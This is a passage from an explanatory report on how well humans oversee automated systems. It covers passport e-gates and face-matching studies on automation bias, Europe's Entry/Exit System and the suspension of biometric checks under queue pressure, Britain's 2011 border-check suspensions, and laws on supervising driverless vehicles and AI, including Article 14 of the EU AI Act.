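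Some of this shift is what a sensible person would do if all mistakes were equally costly. Suppose the officer wants to minimise the total cost of errors. The evidence that a traveller is an impostor should then outweigh the evidence that they are genuine by a ratio of at least

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of stopping a genuine traveller / cost of missing an impostor)

where p is the prevalence of impostors. If the two errors cost the same, the ratio is 1 when half of all travellers are impostors, 9 when one in ten is, and 999 when one in 1,000 is. If missing an impostor is 100 times as costly, the last figure falls to about 10.

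Border Force instructs officers to treat anyone the gate rejects as a possible impostor. This instruction, like the greater harm of missing an impostor, pushes officers toward stopping people. But an officer at a busy desk sees the delay caused by every unnecessary stop and hardly ever hears about a missed impostor. Mueller and colleagues suggest that officials who understand the possible consequences of a miss may be less affected than volunteers by how rare impostors are, though they had no data from police or border staff to test this.

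Long sessions and time pressure also reduced accuracy in face-matching experiments that Fysh and Bindemann cite.

### An illustrative gate and its officers

To illustrate how the gate's errors combine with the officers', suppose that 10 of 100,000 travellers are impostors. If the gate wrongly accepts 5% of impostors and wrongly rejects 3% of genuine travellers, officers receive about 3,000 genuine travellers and 9.5 impostors.

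| Impostors | Officers miss 14% | Officers miss 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Gate accepts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gate rejects, officer admits | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Total entering | 1.8 | 4.3 |

The 14% comes from the Sydney live test. The 40% is an assumption about the effect that the rarity of impostors might have, and it falls within the range that Papesh and Goldinger found. About one in 317 referrals at this desk is an impostor, a lower rate than in either study.

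In both cases, most of the impostors who enter are people the gate had caught. If g is the share of impostors the gate accepts and m is the share of the rest that officers miss, then the share who enter is

g + (1 − g)m

An impostor therefore needs to fool only the gate or the officer, not both. If the gate's rejections were final, only 0.5 impostors would enter, but 3,000 genuine travellers would be refused entry. The officer mainly helps by admitting those travellers, but the second check also gives some impostors another chance to enter.

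Better matching by officers would keep out more impostors than better software. If the gate accepted 1% of impostors instead of 5%, and officers still missed 40% of the rest, about 4.1 of every 10 impostors would enter instead of 4.3. If the gate still accepted 5% but officers missed 14% instead of 40%, about 2.5 more of every 10 would be kept out.

The officers would also wrongly suspect some genuine travellers. If they did so at a rate of 6%, as in Sydney, they would suspect about 180, as well as the 8 impostors they caught at the lower miss rate. They would then have to use further questions and document checks to separate the two groups.

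The real result could be better or worse. Impostors whom the gate rejects may look less like the photograph than those it accepts, which would make them easier for an officer to catch. Officers can also find other grounds for suspicion. But the number of impostors is a guess, since *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* notes that nobody knows the scale of the problem at the UK border. The 5% is also much higher than Frontex's projection of 0.1%, although it might be realistic for impostors who choose a passport carefully.

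### Seeing the algorithm's answer first

An officer usually knows what the gate decided, although the calculation treats the two judgements as separate. Fysh and Bindemann describe displays that show the operator how closely a traveller matches the photograph and warn of possible mismatches. To test whether such information affects people, they showed students 210 pairs of faces, 15 of them mismatched. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and the rest were "unresolved".

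Thirty students took part in each of three experiments.

| Instructions | Mismatches spotted with a correct label | Mismatches spotted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | 69% | 61% |
| Check each pair carefully, because some labels are wrong | 70% | 48% |

In the third experiment, the students received feedback during the first block of trials and saw no wrong labels until the last block. By then they had good reason to trust the labels, and the gap between correct and wrong labels on mismatches grew to 39 percentage points. Of the three experiments, this one is closest to an officer's experience of a reliable gate. But each student saw only one mismatch with a wrong label in the last block, so the figure depends on 30 judgements and could easily be too high or too low.

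Wrong labels also made the students reject more genuine pairs. In the second experiment, they accepted 85% of genuine pairs when the label was right and 66% when it was wrong. An officer who defers to a gate's wrong decision could therefore delay the passport's owner as well as admit an impostor.

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the students may have paid attention to the labels instead of the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found evidence against this. They gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces and excluded 33 people who failed a check with celebrity faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces, while others also saw a verdict that they were told came from either a computer or a person.

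Volunteers accepted 25% of mismatched pairs as the same person when the verdict was "same" and 17% when it was "different", compared with 19% when they saw no verdict. Their ability to tell matched from mismatched pairs did not change significantly, with d′ at 1.24 after "same" and 1.38 after "different". However, they needed less resemblance to call two faces the same person after "same" than after "different".

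Volunteers were swayed as much by a verdict said to come from a person as by one said to come from a computer, although more of them distrusted people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. If people can follow a source they say they distrust, telling officers to be sceptical of the gate may not stop its verdict from swaying them. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) later found that an algorithm influenced people more when the faces were masked, which makes them harder to compare.

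Knowing that the gate rejected a traveller could help the officer at the referrals desk a little. But Howard and colleagues warn that if most rejections have an innocent cause, people may get into the habit of explaining them away. In the illustrative example, an officer who admitted everyone would be right 99.7% of the time.

### When people overrule an accurate algorithm

Volunteers also overrule algorithms that are right. Mueller and colleagues tested this with a real algorithm that made no errors on their 160 pairs of faces, 10% of which showed different people. They told participants that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Participants could have scored 100% by copying its answers, but none did.

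One group saw only the system's verdict, while another saw its similarity score and knew the threshold. The two groups were equally good at telling matches from mismatches, but those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to say "match" and missed more mismatches. People who saw the score changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold, as they should. This is a good reason to show officers the score, but the system never erred, so the experiment did not test whether the score would help them catch a false match.

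In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants looked at each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, gave an answer, saw an algorithm's verdict and then gave a final answer. The algorithm was right 92.3% of the time, and participants knew its accuracy.

Participants' accuracy averaged 65.3% by themselves and 78.9% with the algorithm's help, which was still well below the algorithm's own score. When the algorithm was wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its answer, because some who had first answered correctly switched to the wrong answer. Those who had only guessed switched to the algorithm's answer in 30% of cases when it was right and 33% when it was wrong, so they were poor at telling good advice from bad.

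Asking an officer to decide before seeing the gate's verdict is therefore not enough if the officer can then revise the decision. The experiment may have exaggerated this weakness, because participants could not look at the faces again once the verdict appeared, as an officer at a desk can. But officers also face time pressure, and participants changed their answers more often after seeing the faces for two seconds than for ten.

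### Combining independent judgements

An alternative is to keep the two judgements separate, so that neither can influence the other, and combine them with a fixed rule. One such rule puts the officer's confidence and the algorithm's score on the same scale and averages them. Hua and colleagues note that earlier research achieved significant gains this way, with the combination more accurate than either the person or the algorithm alone.

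Signal detection theory gives an idea of the possible gain. If the person and the algorithm make unrelated errors, and the rule gives each the right weight, the combined sensitivity is

d′ combined = √(d′ person² + d′ algorithm²)

A person who is much worse than an algorithm at matching faces can still improve the combined decision, as long as the rule for combining their judgments gives the person less weight. Suppose the person has a d′ of 1.4, about the same as Howard and colleagues' volunteers who saw no verdict, and the algorithm has a d′ of 3. With thresholds that balance the two kinds of error, the person is wrong 24% of the time and the algorithm 6.7%. Combined, they have a d′ of 3.3 and are wrong 4.9% of the time.

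The gain shrinks if people and algorithms struggle with the same faces. In this example, it disappears if their errors correlate at about 0.47. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between people's average similarity ratings and the algorithm's scores for matching pairs. The correlation for a single officer would probably be lower, because averaging removes individual quirks, but the officer's and algorithm's errors are still likely to be somewhat related.

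Accuracy also depends on who compares the faces. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues compared several groups of people with algorithms on a difficult test. According to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), the groups included forensic examiners who write reports for courts, reviewers who make faster decisions in work such as visa checks, and "super-recognisers", who have a natural talent for identifying faces. Phillips and colleagues found that all three groups were more accurate than students and fingerprint examiners, although individuals varied widely. Howard and colleagues cite the study as evidence that combining examiners' independent decisions with an algorithm's improves accuracy.

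When choosing officers, the kind of error they tend to make matters as well as their overall accuracy. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently but leaned towards answering "same person", which at a border risks admitting impostors. Forensic examiners were slower and showed no such bias. Howard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which super-recognisers leaned towards "different people" on difficult comparisons, so an agency would need to test its own candidates for both kinds of error.

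Researchers found most of the gains from combining judgements in tests without a queue of travellers. To use the method fully, a border agency would need an officer to judge every traveller's face, which would defeat the purpose of the gates. The agency could use it only at the referrals desk, where officers already look at each face, but this would not catch impostors whom the gate accepts. An officer who knows that the gate rejected a traveller also cannot judge the face fully independently.

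## Europe's Entry/Exit System and checks relaxed under pressure

An impostor who looks like the photograph in a borrowed passport may fool both a gate and an officer, but is less likely to pass a fingerprint check. The European Union now takes fingerprints from non-EU visitors at its outer border. Officers sometimes stop taking them when queues get too long, and British officers dropped checks for the same reason in 2011.

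### What the system records

The **Entry/Exit System (EES)** is a database that replaces passport stamps for non-EU nationals who visit for up to 90 days in any 180-day period. It covers the 29 Schengen countries, which people can usually travel between without passport checks. It records each traveller's passport details, entries and exits, and calculates how long they may stay.

Travel Extra's *E-Day* (2026) reports that the border authority also takes a facial image and four fingerprints at the first crossing. On later trips, a match on either the face or the fingerprints is enough, according to Prompt Media's *Un an de la operaționalizarea Sistemului de Intrare/Ieșire (EES)* (2026). First registration takes longer than later visits, and much longer than a stamp, because after examining the passport the officer needs a usable photograph, readable prints and a new file. For the first six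 months, officers also had to stamp passports because the new records were incomplete.

Kiosks can do part of this work. According to LBC's *Fears of renewed queues for travellers*, travellers use them to scan their passports, give fingerprints and have their photographs taken, and to confirm their details on later visits. The rules also allow self-service systems to verify people who already have a file. Border guards still decide whom to admit, and may ask visitors how long they are staying and whether they can afford it.

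At Milan's Linate airport in April 2026, only 34 of 156 passengers boarded a flight to Manchester. One of those left behind said that two officers were using a single biometric machine while about 16 others stood idle, according to Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports*. Romanian border police use a mobile app to collect biometric data from passengers before they reach the booths, including those arriving by bus, train or ship.

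### From a phased start to an informal pause

*Regulation (EU) 2025/1534 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) spread the launch of the Entry/Exit System over 180 days and set minimum targets for each country, because starting at every border crossing on the same day would have put both the database and the flow of passengers at risk.

| Date | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2025 | Use the system at one or more crossing points; biometric data optional for 60 days |
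| 11 November 2025 | Register 10% of estimated crossings |
| 10 January 2026 | Register 35%; take biometric data at half of crossing points |
| 11 March 2026 | Register 50%; take biometric data at all crossing points |
| 31 March 2026 | Register every traveller the system covers |
| 10 April 2026 | Full operation |

In December 2025, the European Commission told airlines that the launch was going smoothly overall, according to minutes from eu-LISA (2025), the EU agency that runs the database. The same month, Portugal suspended the system at Lisbon Airport for three months after reported waits of seven hours, according to Euronews' *EU’s Entry/Exit System rollout delayed until September* (2026).

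Full operation led to waits of two to three hours at airports across Europe, according to airport and airline associations. On 11 April, the day after the launch, Lisbon, Porto and Faro airports suspended biometric collection in the morning and resumed it in the afternoon. By July, the industry was reporting queues of up to five hours and flights leaving with empty seats, according to PAX News' *Airlines, airports call to suspend EES during peak holiday period* (2026).

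IamExpat's *Summer delays expected at airports as EU rejects calls to pause EES* reported that the EU rejected a full suspension of the system as "not needed" and "not possible", and counted only 20 "difficult spots" among 1,500 crossing points. That is just over 1%, but if those spots include major airports, they handle a much larger share of passengers.

The legal power to suspend biometric collection expired on 6 September 2026. At least nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, then reportedly received informal approval to keep suspending collection, with no new deadline. The Commission declined to comment, according to Biometric Update's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*.

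In October, a Commission spokesman said that the system generally worked very well and that national authorities should deal with the remaining problems (ABC Color, *El sistema de control de fronteras de la UE deniega 80.000 entradas*, 2026). In late November, the travel industry alliance Tourism Manifesto asked the EU to restore the power to suspend biometric data collection. It expected stricter enforcement from January 2027 (ABC Color, *Sector turístico pide suspender la recogida de datos biométricos en las fronteras*, 2026). On 2 December, the industry was still calling waits at European airports "unacceptable" (Cudahy, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*, 2026).

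The system had recorded nearly 230 million entries and exits by its first anniversary. Countries had refused entry to about 80,000 people, including some 2,000 whom the Commission described as security threats. These figures are weak evidence of the value of fingerprints, because the most common reason for refusal in July was that the traveller could not properly justify the visit, which a guard can find out by asking questions.

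Romania's six cases of identity fraud are better evidence, though six is a small number for a year, because fingerprint checks are meant to find people like these. Each person was using a passport in another name and was subject to an arrest warrant or an entry ban under their real one.

### The rules for suspending biometric collection

Under the regulation, each country decides whether to suspend the system at a crossing point, without needing the Commission's permission. Until 10 April 2026, a country could suspend all or part of the system if a technical failure seriously disrupted operations, or if exceptional traffic made waits excessive. The regulation set no time limit, although its preamble called for the shortest period possible. The three-month suspension at Lisbon airport is hard to reconcile with the preamble, unless the airport's problems took that long to fix.

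From 10 April, countries could suspend only the biometric part of the checks, for up to six hours at a time and only because of exceptional traffic. This power was to last 90 days, plus another 60 if fewer than 80% of the files from the phased start contained biometric data. In January, months before eu-LISA was due to report that percentage, the Commission was already promising flexibility for the summer, according to Euronews (2026).

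During a partial suspension, officers still had to check passports and record entries and exits. During a full suspension, they recorded nothing in the system but continued ordinary border checks and consulted the EU's visa database directly. In both cases, the country had to tell the Commission and eu-LISA the reason and expected duration within six hours, so the notice could arrive after a short suspension had ended. The notice created a record, but nobody had to approve the decision. The regulation did not define an "excessive" wait or say how soon a country could start another suspension.

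A suspension can have effects after the queue has cleared. A file without fingerprints cannot help show that the same person has returned under a different name. An officer also has to take the missing prints on a later trip, so some of the work is only postponed. Meanwhile, officers must rely on comparing the traveller's face with the passport, and even experienced officers make mistakes when doing this.

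### The dispute over staffing and software

In a February 2026 letter, airport and airline associations blamed the delays on too few border guards, unresolved technical problems and low use of an app that lets travellers register in advance, according to Biometric Update's *Major air travel organizations urge EU to allow EES suspensions*. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES* reported that only two countries had launched the app by November. In reply to an industry appeal, Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner responsible for borders, said the rules were already flexible and that staffing might also be causing delays, according to PAX News.

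The two sides disagree more about the remedy than about the causes. Industry groups, too, have pointed to problems with software and connections in individual countries rather than with the EU's central database. In early September, French software still did not work at Dover, the Eurotunnel terminal or London St Pancras, and more guards would not have fixed it. According to CAPA's *ACI EUROPE and A4E call for 'immediate' EES operational changes*, the associations want a permanent power to suspend biometric collection. But Brunner wants countries to eliminate the queues by Christmas.

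Brussels Airport is short of capacity, and passengers there waited up to five hours in September. A representative of Belgium's interior minister said that police staffed all 12 desks in arrivals, but that the airport's infrastructure could process only 500 to 600 passengers from non-Schengen flights an hour. On busy days nearly 3,500 arrive between 6 and 10 a.m., according to UA.News' *Commissioner Brunner calls for airport queues to be eliminated by Christmas*.

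If the desks are the bottleneck, these figures imply the following.

1. Each passenger takes 72 to 86 seconds at a desk.
2. In four hours, the desks handle 2,000 to 2,400 people.
3. At 10 a.m., 1,100 to 1,500 people are still waiting, and clearing them takes another two to three hours.
4. To keep up, the airport would need 18 to 21 desks, or officers would have to spend no more than 49 seconds on each passenger.

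A border force cannot add desks during the morning rush or control when flights land. If it cannot let the queue grow, it has to spend less time on each passenger, and skipping fingerprints is an obvious way to do that. Waymo's agents faced a similar backlog during the San Francisco blackout.

Belgium was reportedly among the countries with informal permission to suspend biometric collection. Either the police in Brussels kept taking fingerprints when the queues were worst, or skipping them did not save enough time to prevent long queues.

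### What British officers stopped checking in 2011

In autumn 2011, inspectors at Heathrow Terminal 3 noticed that officers were applying security checks inconsistently. The chief inspector, John Vine, raised this with the UK Border Agency, which ran border control at the time. This led to the suspension of Brodie Clark, the head of the agency's Border Force, and to a national investigation. *An investigation into border security checks* (Vine, 2012) described three main ways officers had reduced checks.

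| Reduced check | What officers left out | Times used | What ministers had authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings Index | Watchlist searches for some passengers | 354 | A 2007 policy allowed it when crowding put passengers at risk |
| Secure ID | Comparing visa holders' fingerprints with those from their applications | 482, of which 463 at Heathrow | No clear policy at first; the Home Secretary excluded it on 19 May 2011 |
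| Level 2 pilot | Routinely opening the chips in European passports, and watchlist searches for European children in families or school groups | 2,081 | The Home Secretary approved it on 22 July 2011 for unreasonably long queues |

During the 99-day pilot, officers at the inspected ports used Level 2 about 21 times a day in total. The office of the Home Secretary, Theresa May, had written that its use should not be routine but did not define what counted as a reasonable queue, and ports interpreted the instruction differently.

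The fingerprint suspensions caused the most serious dispute. Most of those with recorded times lasted between one and four hours. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee (UK Parliament, 2011), Clark described them as an operational response that his colleagues on the agency's board knew about. He had a reasonable case for the earlier suspensions, because the agency had no written policy and Vine could not say whether they were authorised. But 106 suspensions took place after Theresa May had ruled them out. In July, senior officials discussed suspending fingerprint checks in "extreme circumstances" that might arise up to 12 times a week at two Heathrow terminals, which is often enough that the agency should have planned for them.

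Officers generally continued to search the watchlist while fingerprint checks were suspended, which limited the risk. Watchlist suspensions averaged a total of only about 100 minutes a month across all ports, according to an analysis on an LSE blog. A larger gap was that, from 2007, officers did not search the watchlist for Europeans arriving by Eurostar from Disneyland Paris and other French resorts, because the agency considered them low-risk, not because of sudden queues. About 500,000 people probably entered this way, and Vine found no evidence that ministers had approved it.

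### Crowd safety and the record of a relaxed check

It is reasonable to drop a check if an arrivals hall is so packed that people might otherwise be crushed. Under Britain's 2007 instructions, officers first had to work with the port to slow the flow of passengers. They could check only some passengers against the watchlist if the port authority or emergency services thought the danger could not be reduced any other way. Even then, officers had to examine every passport and check everyone from outside Europe against the watchlist.

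Officers invoked the policy much more often than ministers had expected. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee said it was meant for emergencies such as a terminal fire, but officers had used it 100 times at Calais alone, according to IFSEC Insider's *MPs shocked at inappropriate easing of border controls*. SHP's *Health and safety used as excuse by harried border-control staff* reported that the committee criticised the agency for making health and safety a "routine" excuse. The danger may have been real, since a small hall can become unsafe every holiday weekend, but such frequent use shows that it was predictable and that the port needed more space or more officers.

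Vine found that managers and ministers had no common understanding of when a long queue became a safety problem. A limit on the number of people in the hall would be clearer than a limit on waiting time, because a three-hour queue can be miserable without being dangerous. Once the hall reached that limit, the port could hold passengers elsewhere before dropping any checks. Tourism Manifesto says this already happens in Europe, where passengers have had to stay on their aircraft until the terminal had room. That protects the people in the hall but disrupts flight schedules.

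If officers record when and why they relax a check, managers can compare the suspensions with staffing and see which ports need help. In Britain, port records often did not match central ones, and some included no reason for a suspension. The agency could not fully explain why officers switched off the passport-chip readers 14,812 times in the first half of 2011. Vine wrote that senior managers could have discovered everything he found if they had supervised the ports properly.

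The EES makes some omissions easier to trace, because a file without fingerprints shows that nobody took them, even if the country never reports a suspension. If officers create no file, there is no such trace. LBC reported that Greek border officials appear to have unofficially exempted British passengers from the system's checks. An unofficial exemption leaves a verification gap because the rules still require those checks. Under a lawful suspension, the country lifts the requirement for a few hours and notifies the authorities.

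The regulation required countries to notify only officials and, where relevant, airports and carriers of a suspension. Announcing it publicly could help an impostor choose when to travel, but secrecy would not give much protection. Heathrow's fingerprint suspensions came mainly at the busiest times of day, which an impostor could have guessed.

After Vine's report, May promised new rules that would specify how officers must keep records and forbid unauthorised suspensions of checks, according to The Independent. The rules did not add capacity at the border. In April 2012, Border Force missed its 45-minute target for non-European passengers at every Heathrow terminal, according to Immigration Barrister's *Committee calls for risk based check pilot at borders*. The longest waits nationally had been close to two hours or more every month since June 2011, which was before the pilot began, so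 stricter checking was not the only cause of the delays. In July 2012, the committee that had criticised the suspensions asked the Home Office to bring back the risk-based pilot, and to reassess how many officers it needed if it kept checking everyone in full, according to UK Parliament (2012).

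## What the law requires of a human supervisor

Some of the British officers who skipped fingerprint checks in 2011 broke a rule that ministers had set. Companies that run driverless vehicles have had fewer such rules to follow, because many countries are still deciding what to require of the vehicles' human supervisors. The laws differ most on who must supervise, what that person must be able to do, how many machines one person may cover, and who checks compliance.

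### Germany's technical supervisor

In 2021, Germany legalised driverless vehicles in regular service, within operating areas that an authority has approved. Its Road Traffic Act, reproduced in Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (2003), provides for a **technical supervisor**, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it.

The vehicle must be able to drive without permanent monitoring, so the human supervises on request. A set procedure applies when the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule.

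1. The vehicle brings itself to a minimal risk condition. German law defines this more strictly than SAE International does, as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal, and approves it if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
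4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre when there is some other situation the vehicle cannot handle. The vehicle must check the instruction, and stop safely instead if following it would endanger people. If the vehicle signals that it needs to be deactivated, the supervisor must deactivate it immediately. Passengers can also deactivate it themselves. After any stop in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers.

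The third step is stricter than the government first proposed. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) would have required the supervisor to approve a manoeuvre once the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed an assessment. The law now in force also makes approval depend on the manoeuvre being safe. A supervisor with a poor image therefore has no duty to approve, which in principle closes one kind of verification gap. Under such a rule, the Waymo agent in Austin should have left the car where it was if the image didn't show the school bus's signals. The rule would not have helped if the agent had a clear image and misread it.

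The government created the role mainly because it needed a responsible person to make driverless vehicles compatible with international road traffic rules. Under a UN forum's 2018 recommendations, a person must at least be able to deactivate the vehicle, from any distance. The government wanted an individual in the role because it feared that an institution's internal organisation could interfere with the duties. None of this is evidence that the supervisor will catch many errors.

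### Qualifications, workload and records

The supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, electrical or vehicle engineering. The implementing ordinance, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), also requires training by the manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle and a clean enough driving record.

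However, the person who approves a manoeuvre may have no engineering qualification, because the supervisor can use helpers with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These helpers must train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. The test is probably more relevant than an engineering degree, which doesn't help someone see whether a bus's lights are flashing.

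Neither the Act's rules on technical supervision nor the ordinance's section on supervisors limits how many vehicles one person may supervise. The government wrote that a supervisor could cover several, as long as they could fulfil their duties in each case.

Those duties could still indirectly limit how many vehicles one person supervises. Before a vehicle may leave a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate why it stopped and whether it needed to, and record the result. If a defect caused the stop, someone must drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. In the earlier blackout example, replacing each 30-second answer with a two-minute investigation would cut the fan-out from 7 to 2.5. If a stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards. That would clear the road faster only if the company had enough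 people to move the vehicles.

The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and usually a state authority approves the operating area. The vehicle's keeper, normally the company that runs it, must prove that a supervisor can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle at all times. If the keeper can no longer guarantee this, the authority must withdraw its approval. But when the authority judges whether an area is suitable, it does not consider unforeseeable circumstances such as force majeure. A citywide power cut might count as one, so an operator could get approval for an area without showing how its vehicles would handle a blackout there.

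German law requires the vehicle's keeper to record how often and when supervisors approve manoeuvres, the delay on the connection, and every command sent to the vehicle from outside. The authorities can demand these records when their work requires them. Waymo withheld similar figures from Senator Markey as trade secrets. German law does not make the keeper's records public either, but the federal authority may share anonymous data with universities, and people with a claim after an accident can request the relevant records.

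German law also gives the supervisor some protection from the blame that Elish describes. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, the vehicle's keeper must compensate accident victims even if nobody was at fault. The law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault, but a technical supervisor is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty. These rules cover compensation and would not stop a prosecutor from charging a supervisor with a crime.

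For trials of driverless functions, the ordinance instead requires a reliable supervisor who is on site and monitors the vehicle constantly. Rafaela Vasquez had the same kind of monitoring task, and it has the same weaknesses here. A separate ordinance has covered remote driving since 2025 and requires the remote driver and their equipment to be in Germany.

### Britain, California and China

The table compares three other sets of rules, each from a different stage in the technology's development.

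| | Who supervises | What they must do | Vehicles per person | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A licensed company | Detect and respond to problems during journeys | No number in the Act | Government licensing and incident inspectors |
| California, driverless testing rules of 2018 | A remote operator with the right driving licence | Monitor the vehicle and talk to passengers | No number | Department of Motor Vehicles, relying on the company's certification |
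| China, transport ministry guideline of 2023 | A remote safety officer for fully driverless taxis | Deal with emergencies | At most three | City governments, which must consent |

Under Britain's Act, a vehicle does not count as self-driving if it needs continuous human monitoring to be safe enough. A vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. When nobody is in the vehicle to take charge, a licensed operator becomes responsible for problems on the journey.

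The operator's duty is broader than a German supervisor's, because it includes detecting problems as well as reacting to the vehicle's signals. A company could not defend itself by saying that a car had never sent a request for help. But the Act leaves the details to regulations, and the government did not plan to bring in the full system until the second half of 2027. A licence's effectiveness will depend on whether the regulations cover matters such as training, working hours and staffing during a blackout.

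California's 2018 rules require companies testing driverless cars to continuously monitor "the status of the vehicle" and its communication link. A dashboard that shows a car's position and any faults could satisfy this without anyone watching the road. The Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a wider revision in April 2025, so the current rules may differ. Since July 2026, a separate state law has let police issue notices to the company for a driverless car's traffic violations, which gives the state another source of information about errors.

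China's guideline is the only one of these that sets a fixed ratio, which is three cars per person. If it applied to Waymo's 3,000 cars, the company would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. In the blackout example, a pool staffed at that ratio would fall behind only if each car requested help more than once a minute, so the ratio would have prevented the queue. But the cost of employing that many people could remove much of the reason for automating the taxi.

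A fixed ratio also does not adjust for how much help the vehicles need. Even a generous ratio cannot prevent silent failures unless the officers are watching the cars. A regulator could instead require companies to answer requests within a set time, including during a simulated emergency, and let them decide how many people they need. Compliance would be harder to inspect than a headcount.

### Proposals in the United States

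US federal law has no equivalent of the supervisor required by German law. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a national programme called AV STEP, in which companies would submit their safety processes to independent assessment. Because participation would be voluntary, the programme is likely to attract the companies that expect to do well in it.

In March 2026, Senator Markey's office announced that he was preparing a bill on remote assistants. The bill would set standards for their location, qualifications and connection delay, and would require companies to report on their operations. Markey also urged NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices.

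The reporting duty may be the most useful part. Rules on location and delay would probably not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin. If companies had to report how often cars request help and how often the answers are wrong, a regulator could estimate the agents' workload and compare error rates. The announcement did not mention a limit on vehicles per person.

### Guards beside Europe's gates

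The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on checks at its outer border, requires a border guard to supervise the kiosks and gates that travellers use with the Entry/Exit System and to detect inappropriate, fraudulent or abnormal use. A first-time visitor who registers at a kiosk must still see a guard, who checks that the passport and face match what the kiosk recorded. When a machine later carries out the border check itself, a guard monitors the results and either authorises the crossing or refers the traveller for further checks.

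The Code therefore requires both continuous monitoring and exception handling, similar to the work of Britain's monitoring and referrals officers. An impostor who waits in line, looks into the camera and passes the comparison has not used the gate in a visibly abnormal way. The duty to detect fraudulent use formally covers this person, but a guard who receives only a green result lacks the information to carry it out.

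The Code does not limit how many gates a guard may supervise or how long a guard may spend at the screen. Teams from the European Commission and the member states inspect how each country applies the rules, sometimes without notice. They could find an empty monitoring desk, but an ordinary visit would not reveal false matches.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a more general rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

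Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. It requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system. But awareness is a weak safeguard, since wrong labels misled students in Fysh and Bindemann's study even after a warning. A provider could arguably meet this requirement by putting a warning in the manual, even if it didn't change anyone's decisions.

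The rule is stricter for **remote biometric identification**, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically by using a camera to compare faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The benefit of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw the verdict "same" accepted 25% of difficult mismatched pairs of faces. If two reviewers made such errors independently, both would accept a false match about 6% of the time. If they always made the same errors, the figure would stay at 25%. The true figure would probably be in between, because both reviewers see the same faces and the same verdict.

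The Act's two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Border agencies may have good reason to avoid finding a second officer for every match at a busy port. But officers at such ports are also short of time, and in Hua and colleagues' experiment people deferred to the algorithm more often under time pressure.

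### How far Article 14 reaches cars and gates

Article 14 does not apply directly to type-approved cars, although driving systems are a safety-critical use of AI. The Act leaves vehicle type approval, civil aviation and mainline rail under their own product laws. When the Commission writes future technical rules for these products, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. Vehicle law may therefore later require human oversight in a form adapted to vehicles.

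The EU's 2022 type-approval rules for driverless vehicles provide for a remote operator who may intervene but not drive. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, manufacturers can get approval under these rules only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year.

For a passport gate, the answer depends on what the software does.

1. The Act's high-risk category for border control includes systems that detect, recognise or identify people, but excludes the verification of travel documents.
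2. Its biometric category excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be.
3. A gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph on their own passport makes this kind of one-to-one check. It therefore probably falls outside both categories, and Article 14 does not apply to the comparison.
4. A system that searches many records to find out who someone is does more than verify a document, so it can fall within the border category.
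5. If that person has placed their fingers on a scanner, they have taken an active part. The identification is then probably not "remote", so the two-person rule would not apply even without the border exception.

The third step excludes the case of an officer who relies on a gate's wrong match, though this law might seem made for it. The Schengen Borders Code still requires a guard to supervise the gate, but it has no software design requirements comparable to those in Article 14. Neither law applies to British gates.

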